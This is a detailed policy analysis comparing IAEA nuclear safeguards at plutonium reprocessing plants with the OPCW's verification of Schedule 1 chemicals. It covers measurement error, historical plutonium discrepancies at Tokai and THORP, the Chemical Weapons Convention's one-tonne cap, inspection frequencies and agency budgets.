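A balance every ten days would be enough to detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity if the stock inside the plant could be measured without error. Miller also found that weekly balances would be enough, but that finding leaves out the same measurement error, which does not shrink when the period between balances is shorter. Kuperman and colleagues report that one of Rokkasho's systems for measuring plutonium in the process has a total uncertainty of 6 per cent. If it measured 100 kg, the uncertainty would be 6 kg, whether the last stocktaking was a week or a year earlier.

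A full stocktaking also takes about a week, because the operator has to prepare, clean out the equipment, measure the contents and resolve discrepancies. A plant that did this weekly would never run, so the operator instead uses near-real-time accounting, estimating the stock at frequent intervals from instruments, samples and calculations while the plant keeps running.

Slow removal remains a problem even with good weekly figures. A loss of 8 kg spread over a year is about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error in the table. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, but this also adds up the errors. If the errors were independent from week to week, the yearly total would have a standard error of about 11 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 37 kg or more. If they all came from one faulty calibration, the error would be back at 80 kg. An older study in the archive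 of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that inspectors would miss the detection goals for slow diversion even at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year, unless designers added features to help them.

### What the IAEA and Japan added at Rokkasho

Inspectors had already been covering such plants around the clock. At Karlsruhe, they were on duty or on call at all hours. Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, could process about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three daily shifts and sent more for the monthly inventory. The formula that limits IAEA inspection effort allows more inspection at plants with more plutonium.

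At Tokai, the IAEA also had little or no say in the plant's early design, and the first safeguards equipment it tried to add afterwards was unusable or inadequate. So it began work on safeguards for Rokkasho in 1987, long before the plant existed. Between 1988 and 1992, a forum of more than 50 experts, mostly paid for by Japan, recommended near-real-time accounting, unattended instruments, an on-site laboratory and early sharing of design information.

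Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras in the system that followed. Inspectors helped calibrate nearly 100 vessels. They planned to verify the stock inside the process about every ten days, because the automatic sampling system could not draw enough samples at once for a single monthly check. Some of the stock is in columns and evaporators where the liquid never stops moving, so the operator built scale models to learn how to estimate it.

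The laboratory lets inspectors get results quickly without flying every radioactive sample to Austria. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority says that the IAEA and Japan have operated it jointly since 2005. Lyman objects that sharing a laboratory with the plant operator creates opportunities for tampering, and that the IAEA should have its own. The regulator and Ehinger and Johnson say instead that the IAEA shares the laboratory with the state. Sharing with the state is somewhat better, but it still leaves the inspectors dependent on the government they are checking.

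Shared instruments caused a similar difficulty. The expert forum had recommended using the operator's equipment to save money and space, if inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the data. Most of the systems were installed with few protections against tampering, and adding them later was expensive. Inspectors also had to withhold their results until the operator had made its declaration, so that it could not adjust its figures to match. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment.

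Problems remained despite the early start, because the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult and the IAEA could not yet say exactly what it needed. The Japanese built a full copy of the input accountability tank to test it in advance. Even so, during commissioning, air collected under protective sleeves in the real tank and distorted the pressure readings that inspectors use to measure volume. The operator had to cut the sleeves away. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) also describes how designing the data systems when the plant was almost complete caused problems for all parties.

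The IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, shared the cost of the safeguards project, and other IAEA member states supported much of the development work. Ehinger and Johnson give no total, but say that the operator needs to pay the largest share of such costs. The whole plant cost far more. The Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014) put construction at $22 billion, which Japanese consumers were paying through a surcharge on their electricity bills.

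Despite that spending, Japan still has no working plant. Test runs that began in 2006 separated about 4 tonnes of plutonium, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In late 2013, after more than two decades of construction, the owners said the plant would be ready to open in October 2014. In 2015 they said it might not operate until September 2018. Nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (September 2026), a repost of a Japan Times article, described completion as repeatedly postponed. The most elaborate safeguards system the IAEA has designed for a single plant has therefore never had to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

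### Tokai's missing plutonium

In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. Dawn's *Plutonium 'missing' at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg in that time. The gap was nearly 3 per cent of that amount, or about 25 significant quantities. An official blamed it mostly on poor measurements and miscalculation.

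In April the government reduced the figure to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry attributed the earlier number to a computational error and ruled out any removal of plutonium from the plant. Lyman gives a breakdown of the reduction: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into americium, and 12 kg was still in the cladding. He doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and cladding is especially hard to measure.

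The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8 per cent of all the plutonium that should have come out, which is less than the 1 per cent error the IAEA expected at reprocessing plants. Measurement error could therefore plausibly explain all of it, but that would be equally true if someone had taken 8 kg. After 25 years of operation, no recalculation could show whether anyone had.

A plutonium fuel plant at the same site had a different problem. Powder stuck to the inside of its glove boxes, the sealed enclosures where workers handled the material. By 1994, six years after the plant opened, the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the stuck powder from outside, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg. The IAEA asked the operator to open the boxes and recover the powder. The operator resisted until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute,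 made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that it had brought the figure below 10 kg.

France had a similar surprise at Cadarache, where a closed fuel plant was expected to contain about 8 kg of stuck plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues report that the clean-up crew had collected 22 kg by October 2009 and that the final amount might reach 39 kg. The plutonium had probably been in the glove boxes all along, but the accounts had not shown it.

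### The leak at THORP

In February 2005, dissolved fuel was leaking from a broken pipe inside Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), part of the Sellafield nuclear site. That month, an audit of Sellafield reported 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator insisted that nothing had left the site and called THORP's systems for estimating plutonium the most advanced in the world.

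The pipe led to one of the plant's accountability tanks. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, the most likely cause was metal fatigue, because the suspended tank swayed whenever the operator stirred its contents. The leak had begun by August 2004, and the pipe broke completely in January 2005. About 83,000 litres collected on the floor of a shielded cell. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* gives the safety regulator's figures as 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, while Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. On either figure, at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium had leaked.

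The plant's safety case assumed that staff would discover a leak within days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, but this one took at least eight months to discover. Several leak detectors were not working, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) faults the operators for failing to monitor process indicators. The first warning came from the accounts in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards department noticed an unusual difference between the plutonium expected in the fuel and the amount measured. A camera inspection found the leaked liquid on 20 April. The plant did not restart until late 2007, according to Forwood's *Britain's reprocessing boondoggle* (2009).

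So material accounting did work at THORP, at least better than the safety equipment, but it was far too slow for safeguards. Euratom, which inspected the plant, shared the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium within a month. In 2001 the operator and Euratom had jointly described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, the operator said that its accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material closer to real time. Lyman reasonably treats the 2001 claim as a bluff.

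### Can cameras and seals make up the difference?

Critics of reprocessing and the people who designed Rokkasho's safeguards largely agree that measurements cannot statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity at a commercial plant. Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA always recognised this limit. The two groups disagree about what follows from it. Lyman argues that states should not run such plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance of detecting every significant diversion in time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that a state with a large declared plant could divert a significant quantity over about a month without the IAEA noticing.

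According to Johnson, the IAEA responds that accounting is only one source of evidence. Seals on tanks of plutonium solution can show unauthorised withdrawals, and cameras can monitor the spent fuel on its way to the chopping machine. Instruments that track the liquid from tank to tank can show whether the plant is running as the operator declared. Inspectors can also arrive at short notice, take samples and check operating records. To remove plutonium secretly, an operator would have to defeat all of these measures and keep the loss within the measurement error.

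This is a serious reply, because the accounting figures alone don't include the effect of surveillance. But inspectors can't calculate the chance that 70 cameras and 50 instruments will miss 8 kg, as they can for an annual balance. That chance depends on where the devices point, who reviews the recordings and whether someone has found a way around them. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, because there are too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

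Surveillance also depends on knowing every way out of the shielded cells. At Rokkasho, inspectors traced the critical pipes and recorded the layout with a laser scanner before the operator closed the cells. They could not check every feature, and Ehinger and Johnson concede that the inspectors did not always preserve what they had verified. Inspecting the cells again is extremely difficult once they are contaminated.

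Lyman points to another weakness, which better equipment would not remove. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards said the most important factor in its success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. A government that wanted to divert plutonium would not offer such cooperation. At Tokai, even a cooperative operator resisted opening its glove boxes. A hostile one could prolong such a dispute while blaming every discrepancy on powder in the equipment.

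More sensitive alarms would catch smaller losses but also give more false alarms, which Lyman argues are worth accepting when the alternative might be a nuclear weapon. However, Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, warn that operators may ignore or switch off an alarm that is often wrong.

The IAEA has relaxed its approach in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, and may accept longer detection times and less accounting at their declared plants. It reasons that a state would need a secret facility to turn diverted plutonium into a weapon, and that inspectors would hope to find it. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that the IAEA can find every such facility or rule out a second country doing the work.

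Cochran's objection to the one-month goal would apply even if the cameras and accounts worked perfectly. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium compounds into weapon components in one to three weeks. He thinks detection within a month is too slow to catch the diversion before the components exist, and that a month doesn't give diplomatic pressure enough time to stop a government that has decided to build a weapon.

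## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention confine its most dangerous chemicals to so few facilities?

The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids the accounting problem of large reprocessing plants by limiting lawful production of Schedule 1 chemicals to very small amounts. States have little legitimate need for nerve agents, so they could accept limits that no producer of reactor fuel could work under.

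The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states keep to these limits. The limits appear in Part VI of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*'s Verification Annex, which contains the detailed rules on declarations and inspections.

### One tonne per state

A state may make, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and only in types and quantities it can justify for those purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year, counting what it makes, receives from other states and withdraws from old weapons stocks.

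Declared stocks no longer exist. The OPCW (2025) reports in its annual report for 2024 that by July 2023 it had verified the elimination of about 70,494 tonnes of Category 1 chemical weapons, the class that covers Schedule 1 agents. States withdrew only 2.9 tonnes of that total for permitted uses. If all 193 members each held a full tonne today, their combined holdings would be less than 0.3 per cent of the total eliminated.

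A state may make more than small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals only at a single small-scale facility approved by its government. Part VI limits both the quantity made there and the equipment. Production must run in batches, not continuously. No reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres.

The vessel limits mainly stop a state from keeping a factory on standby and calling it a laboratory. Production on the scale of the old arsenals would need much larger equipment, which inspectors could recognise on sight. The limits do not by themselves keep a year's output below one tonne, because five full 100-litre vessels would hold half a tonne of a liquid as dense as water, and staff can run one batch after another.

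The negotiators also had to distinguish this facility from the weapons plants that states had to give up. The Convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, as reproduced by India's national authority, NACWC, excludes the single small-scale facility and any plant with a capacity below one tonne. Fourteen states declared 97 weapons plants, and by the end of 2023 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. A converted plant may not make, process or consume Schedule 1 chemicals, and inspectors may enter it at any time for ten years after conversion. Lawful production is confined to a few sites partly because states destroyed or converted the plants that once made these chemicals in bulk.

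### Why "one site per state" is wrong

The Convention allows each state several Schedule 1 sites under Part VI, but sets much lower limits for all but one of them.

| Type of site | Permitted purposes | Annual production limit | Number per state | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | One tonne, the national ceiling | One | Yes |
| Protective facility | Protection | 10 kg | One | Yes |
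| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg | No fixed number | Yes, if it makes more than 100 g |
| Small laboratory | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g | No fixed number | No |

The additional sites outnumber the small-scale facilities. The OPCW's *Guidelines for the Number, Intensity, Duration, Timing and Mode of Inspections* (2012) counted 27 Schedule 1 facilities in 22 states. Eight were single small-scale facilities, 17 were protective facilities, and two served research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Since a state may have only one small-scale facility and one protective facility, at least three states must have had both. Fourteen of the 22 states had no small-scale facility. The typical Schedule 1 site was therefore a defence laboratory limited to making 10 kg a year, a hundredth of the national ceiling.

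The exemption for small laboratories complicates inspections, because a few grams of nerve agent in an undeclared university laboratory may be lawful. These amounts hardly affect the national ceiling, because it would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to make a tonne in a year. The exemption does not cover protective work, so a defence laboratory cannot use it to avoid declaring the agent it makes for testing masks.

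By the end of March 2026, 24 states had declared planned activity at Schedule 1 facilities for that year. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists them as Australia, Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, Serbia, Singapore, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Belgium, Finland and Serbia declared between eleven days and about five weeks after the 2 October 2025 deadline.

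Germany, Italy and Russia are not on this list, even though they have large chemical industries. The list may already have changed, because the OPCW issued its note on declarations for 2027 on 16 October 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. But the total has changed slowly, from 27 facilities in 2012 to 28 at the end of 2024.

### Before the first batch

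A state that plans a new small-scale facility must declare it to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens. The declaration gives the exact location, a technical description, an inventory of the equipment and detailed diagrams. Before the facility starts operating, the state and the OPCW must also conclude a facility agreement that sets out how inspections will work there.

In an initial inspection, inspectors then compare the building with the declaration and check the size of the reaction vessels. The state must give another 180 days' notice of any planned change. If inspectors later find a vessel that is not in the inventory, they can pursue the discrepancy even if they cannot tell what was made in it.

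The facility agreement settles questions of access early. When the plant at Resende was nearly ready, Brazil and the IAEA were still arguing about what inspectors could see. By 2012, the OPCW had concluded agreements for every declared Schedule 1 facility. Although defence laboratories also have secrets to protect, agreement was probably easier to reach because these facilities are small and do not compete for customers.

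The state then files two declarations a year. At least 90 days before the year begins, it reports which chemicals it expects to make, how much of each and for what purpose. Within 90 days of the year's end, it reports what the facility made, the methods and precursors it used, and what it consumed, received, shipped and stored. The report must include the largest quantity of each chemical in storage at any time during the year, because the one-tonne ceiling applies every day, not just at year's end.

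The convention also restricts transfers, which could otherwise be used to get around the production limits. A state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member and only for a permitted purpose, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. The only exception to this notice period is for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a natural toxin found in some shellfish. Governments may report those on the day of transfer.

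Because both governments report each shipment, the OPCW can compare their accounts. For 2023, 17 states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. Both the sender and the recipient had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the recipient had reported the other. By contrast, 567 of the 807 Schedule 2 and 3 transfers above the declaration threshold (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. Those chemicals move through ordinary trade, where mismatches often have innocent causes, but so many mismatches would make a suspicious one hard to notice.

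### A day's notice, every two years or so

The OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country for a routine inspection of a Schedule 1 facility, and 72 hours' notice for an initial inspection, according to *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* in the US Code of Federal Regulations. The facility has somewhat longer to prepare because the inspectors must then travel there from the point of entry.

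That is much more warning than the two hours an operator gets before inspectors enter a cascade hall. The extra warning probably matters less at a Schedule 1 facility, where inspectors mostly check fixed equipment, stored chemicals and a year or more of records.

The OPCW has carried out about 11 inspections of Schedule 1 facilities a year since 2007. By late 2012, each facility had received an average of 7.9 inspections since the Convention took effect in 1997, or about one every two years. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 11 of the 28 facilities. At that rate, each would be inspected about every two and a half years.

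The treaty does not set how often these facilities are inspected. Part VI states only that the frequency should depend on the risk from the chemicals, the facility and the work there. It left the details to guidelines, which member states did not adopt until 2012. Under these guidelines, officials are to consider the facility agreement, the declarations and earlier findings. In practice, officials also gave special attention to facilities that reported significant production or changes to their installations.

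The OPCW guidelines set no minimum number of visits, no quantity that inspectors must be able to detect, and no period in which they must detect it. By contrast, outsiders can judge the IAEA's inspections against its one-month goal for plutonium, even where the agency cannot meet that goal. The OPCW's approach leaves much more to the judgement of officials, and the member states declared the subject closed when they adopted the guidelines.

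### Thousands of other chemical plants

Inspectors who visit only 28 facilities cannot tell whether someone is making nerve agent in an ordinary chemical factory. The Convention therefore extends inspection to three looser tiers. Schedule 2 covers precursors and toxic chemicals with some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities. The last tier covers plants that make organic chemicals not listed in any schedule.

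| Tier | Inspection threshold | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Notice | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared facility | 28 | 11 (39%) | 24 hours | Set by facility agreement |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 (18%) | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes a year | 374 | 10 (3%) | 120 hours | 24 hours |
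| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The thresholds for inspection are generally about ten times those for declaration, according to NACWC's *Thresholds*. For example, a plant that makes 2 kg a year of the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals must be declared but is not subject to routine inspection.

These tiers support the restrictions on Schedule 1. In every Schedule 2 inspection, inspectors check, among other things, that the site contains no Schedule 1 chemicals, and they take samples to look for undeclared ones. On their first visit, they also assess how easily someone could convert the plant to make toxic chemicals. The OPCW must time Schedule 2 inspections so that sites cannot predict them. It chooses which Schedule 3 plants to inspect by weighted random selection, which takes account of what it knows about each plant and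 spreads inspections fairly among regions.

However, inspections are infrequent. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit an average Schedule 2 site every five and a half years and an average plant in the last tier every 32 years. They used sampling and analysis in only six of their 200 industry inspections that year. The rules also limit how much the OPCW could increase inspections in one country. According to the American Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it may carry out no more than 20 inspections a year in total at Schedule 3 plants and plants in the last tier across the United States. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections worldwide across all four tiers for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

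Schedule 1 facilities make up about 0.6 per cent of the sites open to inspection but received 5.5 per cent of the inspections in 2024. Inspectors visit these most sensitive sites at a higher rate, but most inspections take place elsewhere. A regime that covered only the 28 Schedule 1 facilities would need fewer inspectors but would give almost no assurance about the rest of the chemical industry.

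### Porton Down

Britain publishes an unusually complete record of its declarations and inspections under the Convention. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists them for every year since 1997. Britain's Schedule 1 facility is at Porton Down, the site of the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

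Two British organisations declared Schedule 1 activity each year until 2009, and one has done so since 2010. The OPCW carried out 23 Schedule 1 inspections in Britain from 1997 to 2025.

| Period | Organisations declaring Schedule 1 activity | Inspections | Inspections per organisation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 2 | 15 | 0.58 |
| 2010–2025 | 1 | 8 | 0.50 |

Inspections in Britain became rarer mainly because there was one fewer organisation to inspect. Porton Down has received about as much inspection as the average Schedule 1 facility worldwide.

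Since 2013, inspectors have visited Porton Down in every odd-numbered year and never in an even-numbered one. They came in 2021 even though the pandemic had cut industry inspections worldwide to 80, from 241 in 2019, which suggests the OPCW gave Schedule 1 facilities priority when it could not travel freely. The pattern also makes the visits somewhat predictable. In 2024, staff could have guessed that inspectors would return in 2025, though not on which day. The treaty includes an instruction to keep the timing of Schedule 2 inspections unpredictable, but Part VI, which covers Schedule 1 facilities, has no such instruction.

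The British government reports that the 2025 inspections left no unresolved issues. It also reports activity that OPCW inspectors do not normally see. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and authorised two of them to produce the chemicals. Since only one British organisation files a Schedule 1 declaration, these two presumably make less than 100 grams a year each. Licence holders report their production and use to the government annually. Britain needs those reports to know that it is below the one-tonne ceiling, and the OPCW has to rely largely on the British authorities for that part of the total.

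### What a cap tells inspectors

Part VI gives no reasons for choosing a cap, but the alternatives had obvious drawbacks. A complete ban would have stopped states from testing masks, detectors and treatments against real agents. A rule based only on purpose would have required inspectors to judge intentions, because sarin for testing masks is chemically the same as sarin for a weapon. A government could always say it was planning more tests.

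Inspectors can measure a quantity much more easily than an intention. If they find two tonnes, which is above the treaty's ceiling, the state has broken the rules whatever its scientists say the chemicals are for. A state must also be able to justify amounts below the ceiling, so inspectors might still have to decide whether the 300 kg a laboratory made in a year was too much. If the treaty only required inspectors to count output, they would have to make that judgment about any amount, even an arsenal of hundreds of tonnes.

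A cap also makes measurement errors less important. Suppose a facility declares a stock of 20 kg, and inspectors can measure it with a standard error of 10 per cent, or 2 kg. Even three standard errors above the declared figure, the stock would be only 26 kg. The inspectors can be almost certain that the stock is far below the one-tonne cap, although they could easily miss the loss of 1 kg. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant have to detect such small losses, which is much harder.

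Limits on equipment also give some assurance about what a facility makes between inspections. Production records cover only what staff chose to write down, but the size of the vessels limits how much the facility could have made in each batch, provided nobody replaced the equipment. This makes a two-year gap easier to accept than it would be at an enrichment plant, where a few days may be enough to make material for a weapon.

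The cap's weakness is that a state could comply with it and still lose a deadly amount of a chemical. A kilogram of nerve agent is a thousandth of the national ceiling, but in the wrong hands it could kill many people. Under Part VI, verification at the single small-scale facility aims to check that the declared quantities are correct and, in particular, that they do not exceed one tonne. At the protective and research facilities, inspectors must also verify that the quantities fit the declared need and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to another use. The treaty's wording is thus more demanding for the facilities with the lower limits. Accurate accounts at a small-scale facility should also reveal some diversion, but small losses would be hard to detect, as with any material balance.

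Nuclear inspectors could use a cap in the same way only if states needed very little plutonium. Under the formula used for Rokkasho, inspectors could reliably detect the loss of 8 kg from a plant's annual accounts, given a 1 per cent measurement error, only if the plant processed no more than about 243 kg of plutonium a year. That is 3 per cent of what Rokkasho would handle at full capacity, and no company would build a commercial reprocessing plant to run at that rate.

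## How much inspection does each site get, and what does it cost?

The IAEA's list of enrichment and reprocessing plants and the OPCW's list of Schedule 1 facilities each contain roughly 30 sites. Inspectors visit a Schedule 1 facility every two or three years, but they may visit an enrichment plant twenty times in one year.

### A ceiling that depends on the material

Paragraph 80 of the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, limits how much routine inspection a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts. The NPT Briefing Book reproduces the model agreement in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The limits are measured in man-days and man-years. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and a man-year is 300 man-days. Keeping one inspector in a plant around the clock, in shifts, uses three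 man-days every day.

The inspection ceiling for most plants depends on *E*, the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. A tonne at 5 per cent counts as 2.5 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90 per cent counts as 810.

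Facilities with no more than five effective kilograms get at most one routine inspection a year. Above that, the yearly ceilings are:

- for a reactor or a sealed store, one sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days
- for any other plant with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, 30 × √*E* man-days, with the ceiling never set below 450
- for every other plant, 100 + 0.4 × *E* man-days

A power reactor gets 50 man-days whatever its size.

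For a low-enriched uranium plant, take a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. It can make roughly 140 tonnes of uranium at 5 per cent if it leaves 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 in the tails. Counting only the product,

*E* = 140,000 × 0.05² = 350

100 + 0.4 × 350 = 240 man-days

Shipping the tails out as well would add about 30 man-days, because the agreement gives depleted uranium a very low weight.

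A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, as Rokkasho would at full capacity, has a much higher ceiling:

30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,683 man-days

That is about nine man-years, or 54 times the allowance for a reactor. It would be enough to keep two inspectors in the plant day and night all year, with about 490 man-days left for stocktaking.

The ceiling on inspection rises with the square root of the amount of plutonium a plant handles, so larger plants are allowed fewer inspection days per kilogram. A plant handling one tonne a year has a ceiling of about 950 man-days, while one handling eight tonnes has a ceiling less than three times as high. A measurement error of 1 per cent grows from 10 kg to 80 kg between the two, which makes a theft harder to detect from the larger plant's accounts.

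If the centrifuge plant above handled uranium enriched even slightly beyond 5 per cent, the square-root formula would apply, and for the same *E* its ceiling would rise from 240 to 561 man-days. The normal notice for a routine inspection would also fall from a week to 24 hours. A commercial enrichment plant that stays within 5 per cent is entitled to the same week's notice as a reactor, although the agreement lets the IAEA make some routine inspections unannounced.

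All these figures are upper limits. The agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum that is effective, and lists factors that can raise or lower the amount, such as whether the material is loose or in countable items and how good the state's own accounting is. A state that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities can ask for consultations. But the agreement also calls for the IAEA to concentrate on the stages where material could readily be turned into weapons. An enrichment company could cite the limits on inspection to argue for less of it, while the IAEA could cite this last provision to argue for more.

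### Days in the field

The number of days inspectors actually spend at a given plant is much harder to establish, partly because the IAEA treats what it learns as confidential. Its older safeguards rules, which still apply in India, Israel and Pakistan, forbid it to publish information obtained through safeguards, with narrow exceptions. The IAEA issued *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) as a restricted document for member governments, though it has since appeared online.

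In 2023, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide, which took inspectors more than 14,000 calendar days, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for 2025 of nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, along with nearly 1,000 samples and more than 24,000 seals checked.

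A calendar day in the field is a looser unit than a man-day because the IAEA includes travel and rest days, as well as visits that do not count as routine inspections, such as checks of a plant's design. Even so, 14,000 days spread over 1,300 sites is less than 11 days per site. Averaging 50 man-days at each of the 724 nuclear facilities under safeguards would take 36,200 days. Some small facilities have ceilings well below 50 man-days, but most sites must still be receiving far less inspection than their ceilings allow.

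The large sensitive plants are probably closer to the limit. Inspecting one plant of Rokkasho's size up to its ceiling would take man-days equal to 19 per cent of all the calendar days inspectors spent in the field in 2023.

By a rough check, the IAEA had little room to do more inspection at Tokai. At full capacity, the plant would have handled about a tonne of plutonium a year, which gives the ceiling of 950 man-days of inspection. The IAEA's round-the-clock shifts would have used that up in 316 days, even without the extra inspectors for monthly inventories. However, the plant did not necessarily run all year, and a large stock of plutonium on site would have raised the ceiling.

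If each of the 17 to 21 yearly visits to an enrichment plant in the mid-2000s took two inspectors two days, those visits plus the annual stocktaking, which can take ten inspectors five days, would total about 120 to 135 man-days. That would be roughly half the ceiling for a 1,000-tonne plant. The length of the visits is a guess, so the total shows only the likely order of magnitude.

Counting days in the field also leaves out monitoring by instruments. At the end of 2019 the IAEA had 1,425 cameras at 261 facilities and 162 unattended monitoring systems, most of which measured radiation. It received data remotely from 140 facilities, and the monthly volume had almost tripled since 2015. Staff in Vienna must review that material and keep the equipment running, so part of the cost of inspection has moved from the plant to headquarters.

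### The IAEA's bill

The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification is €171.4 million a year for 2026 and 2027. That is 39 per cent of the agency's operational budget, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), and makes verification by far the largest of its six programmes. The verification budget was €138.7 million in 2018, so it has grown by 24 per cent before adjusting for inflation, while the number of field verifications has stayed at about 3,000 a year.

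Member states froze the IAEA's 2026 budget at its 2025 level, rejecting a proposal to raise it in line with prices. The agency reports that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards continue to grow.

Governments also make voluntary contributions to the IAEA. In 2019 it spent €142.9 million on verification from its regular budget and €20.2 million, or 12 per cent of the total, from these contributions. Staff accounted for 71 per cent of the combined spending, contracts for 8 per cent and equipment for 6 per cent. The year's work included monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, but a breakdown by type of expense doesn't show how much that monitoring cost.

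The IAEA's cost model estimates spending state by state, and a state's total may combine one enrichment plant with dozens of reactors. These totals therefore cannot show what enrichment and reprocessing plants cost to inspect. Staff also use the model to compare options for inspecting a facility.

By a crude estimate, 2,683 man-days of inspection at a plant of Rokkasho's size would cost about €27 million a year. A fact sheet hosted by the American Nuclear Society, with figures that match the IAEA's for 2018, gives 13,612 days in the field. Dividing that year's regular budget by those days gives the rate used here, about €10,200 a day. The rate is somewhat high because it includes laboratories, satellite images and office work that would not all grow with one more plant, but the estimate also leaves out the extra days of travel and rest that 2,683 man-days inside a plant would require. An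 inspectorate based near the plant would avoid some of that travel.

### The OPCW's bill

In 2026 the OPCW will spend €33.2 million on verification, about a fifth of the IAEA's figure and 40 per cent of its own budget. Member states approved 210 industry inspections for that year. For 2027 they approved 241 inspections and provisionally set aside €34.2 million.

Dividing €33.2 million by 210 gives €158,000 per inspection, which overstates the cost. Under the OPCW budget decision, the same inspectors are also expected to carry out inspections connected with chemical weapons stocks and former weapons plants. Verification also includes desk work, such as comparing what two governments have declared about the same shipment. The OPCW would have to do much of this work even if it inspected no chemical factories.

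The difference between the two years better shows the cost of one more inspection. Verification spending rises by €963,000 and the number of industry inspections by 31, or about €31,000 for each extra inspection. Higher pay and prices may account for part of the increase, in which case the true figure is lower. The OPCW may also be using staff and equipment it already has, since it was carrying out 241 inspections a year before the pandemic. An organisation starting from nothing would have to pay more for each inspection.

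Some costs appear elsewhere in the budget. Administration has its own chapter, and another €1.75 million in 2026 goes to a fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and the physical security of OPCW premises. The OPCW needed physical security improvements after demonstrators forced their way into its headquarters in December 2021. An inspectorate that holds industrial secrets has to pay to protect them, even if it visits few sites.

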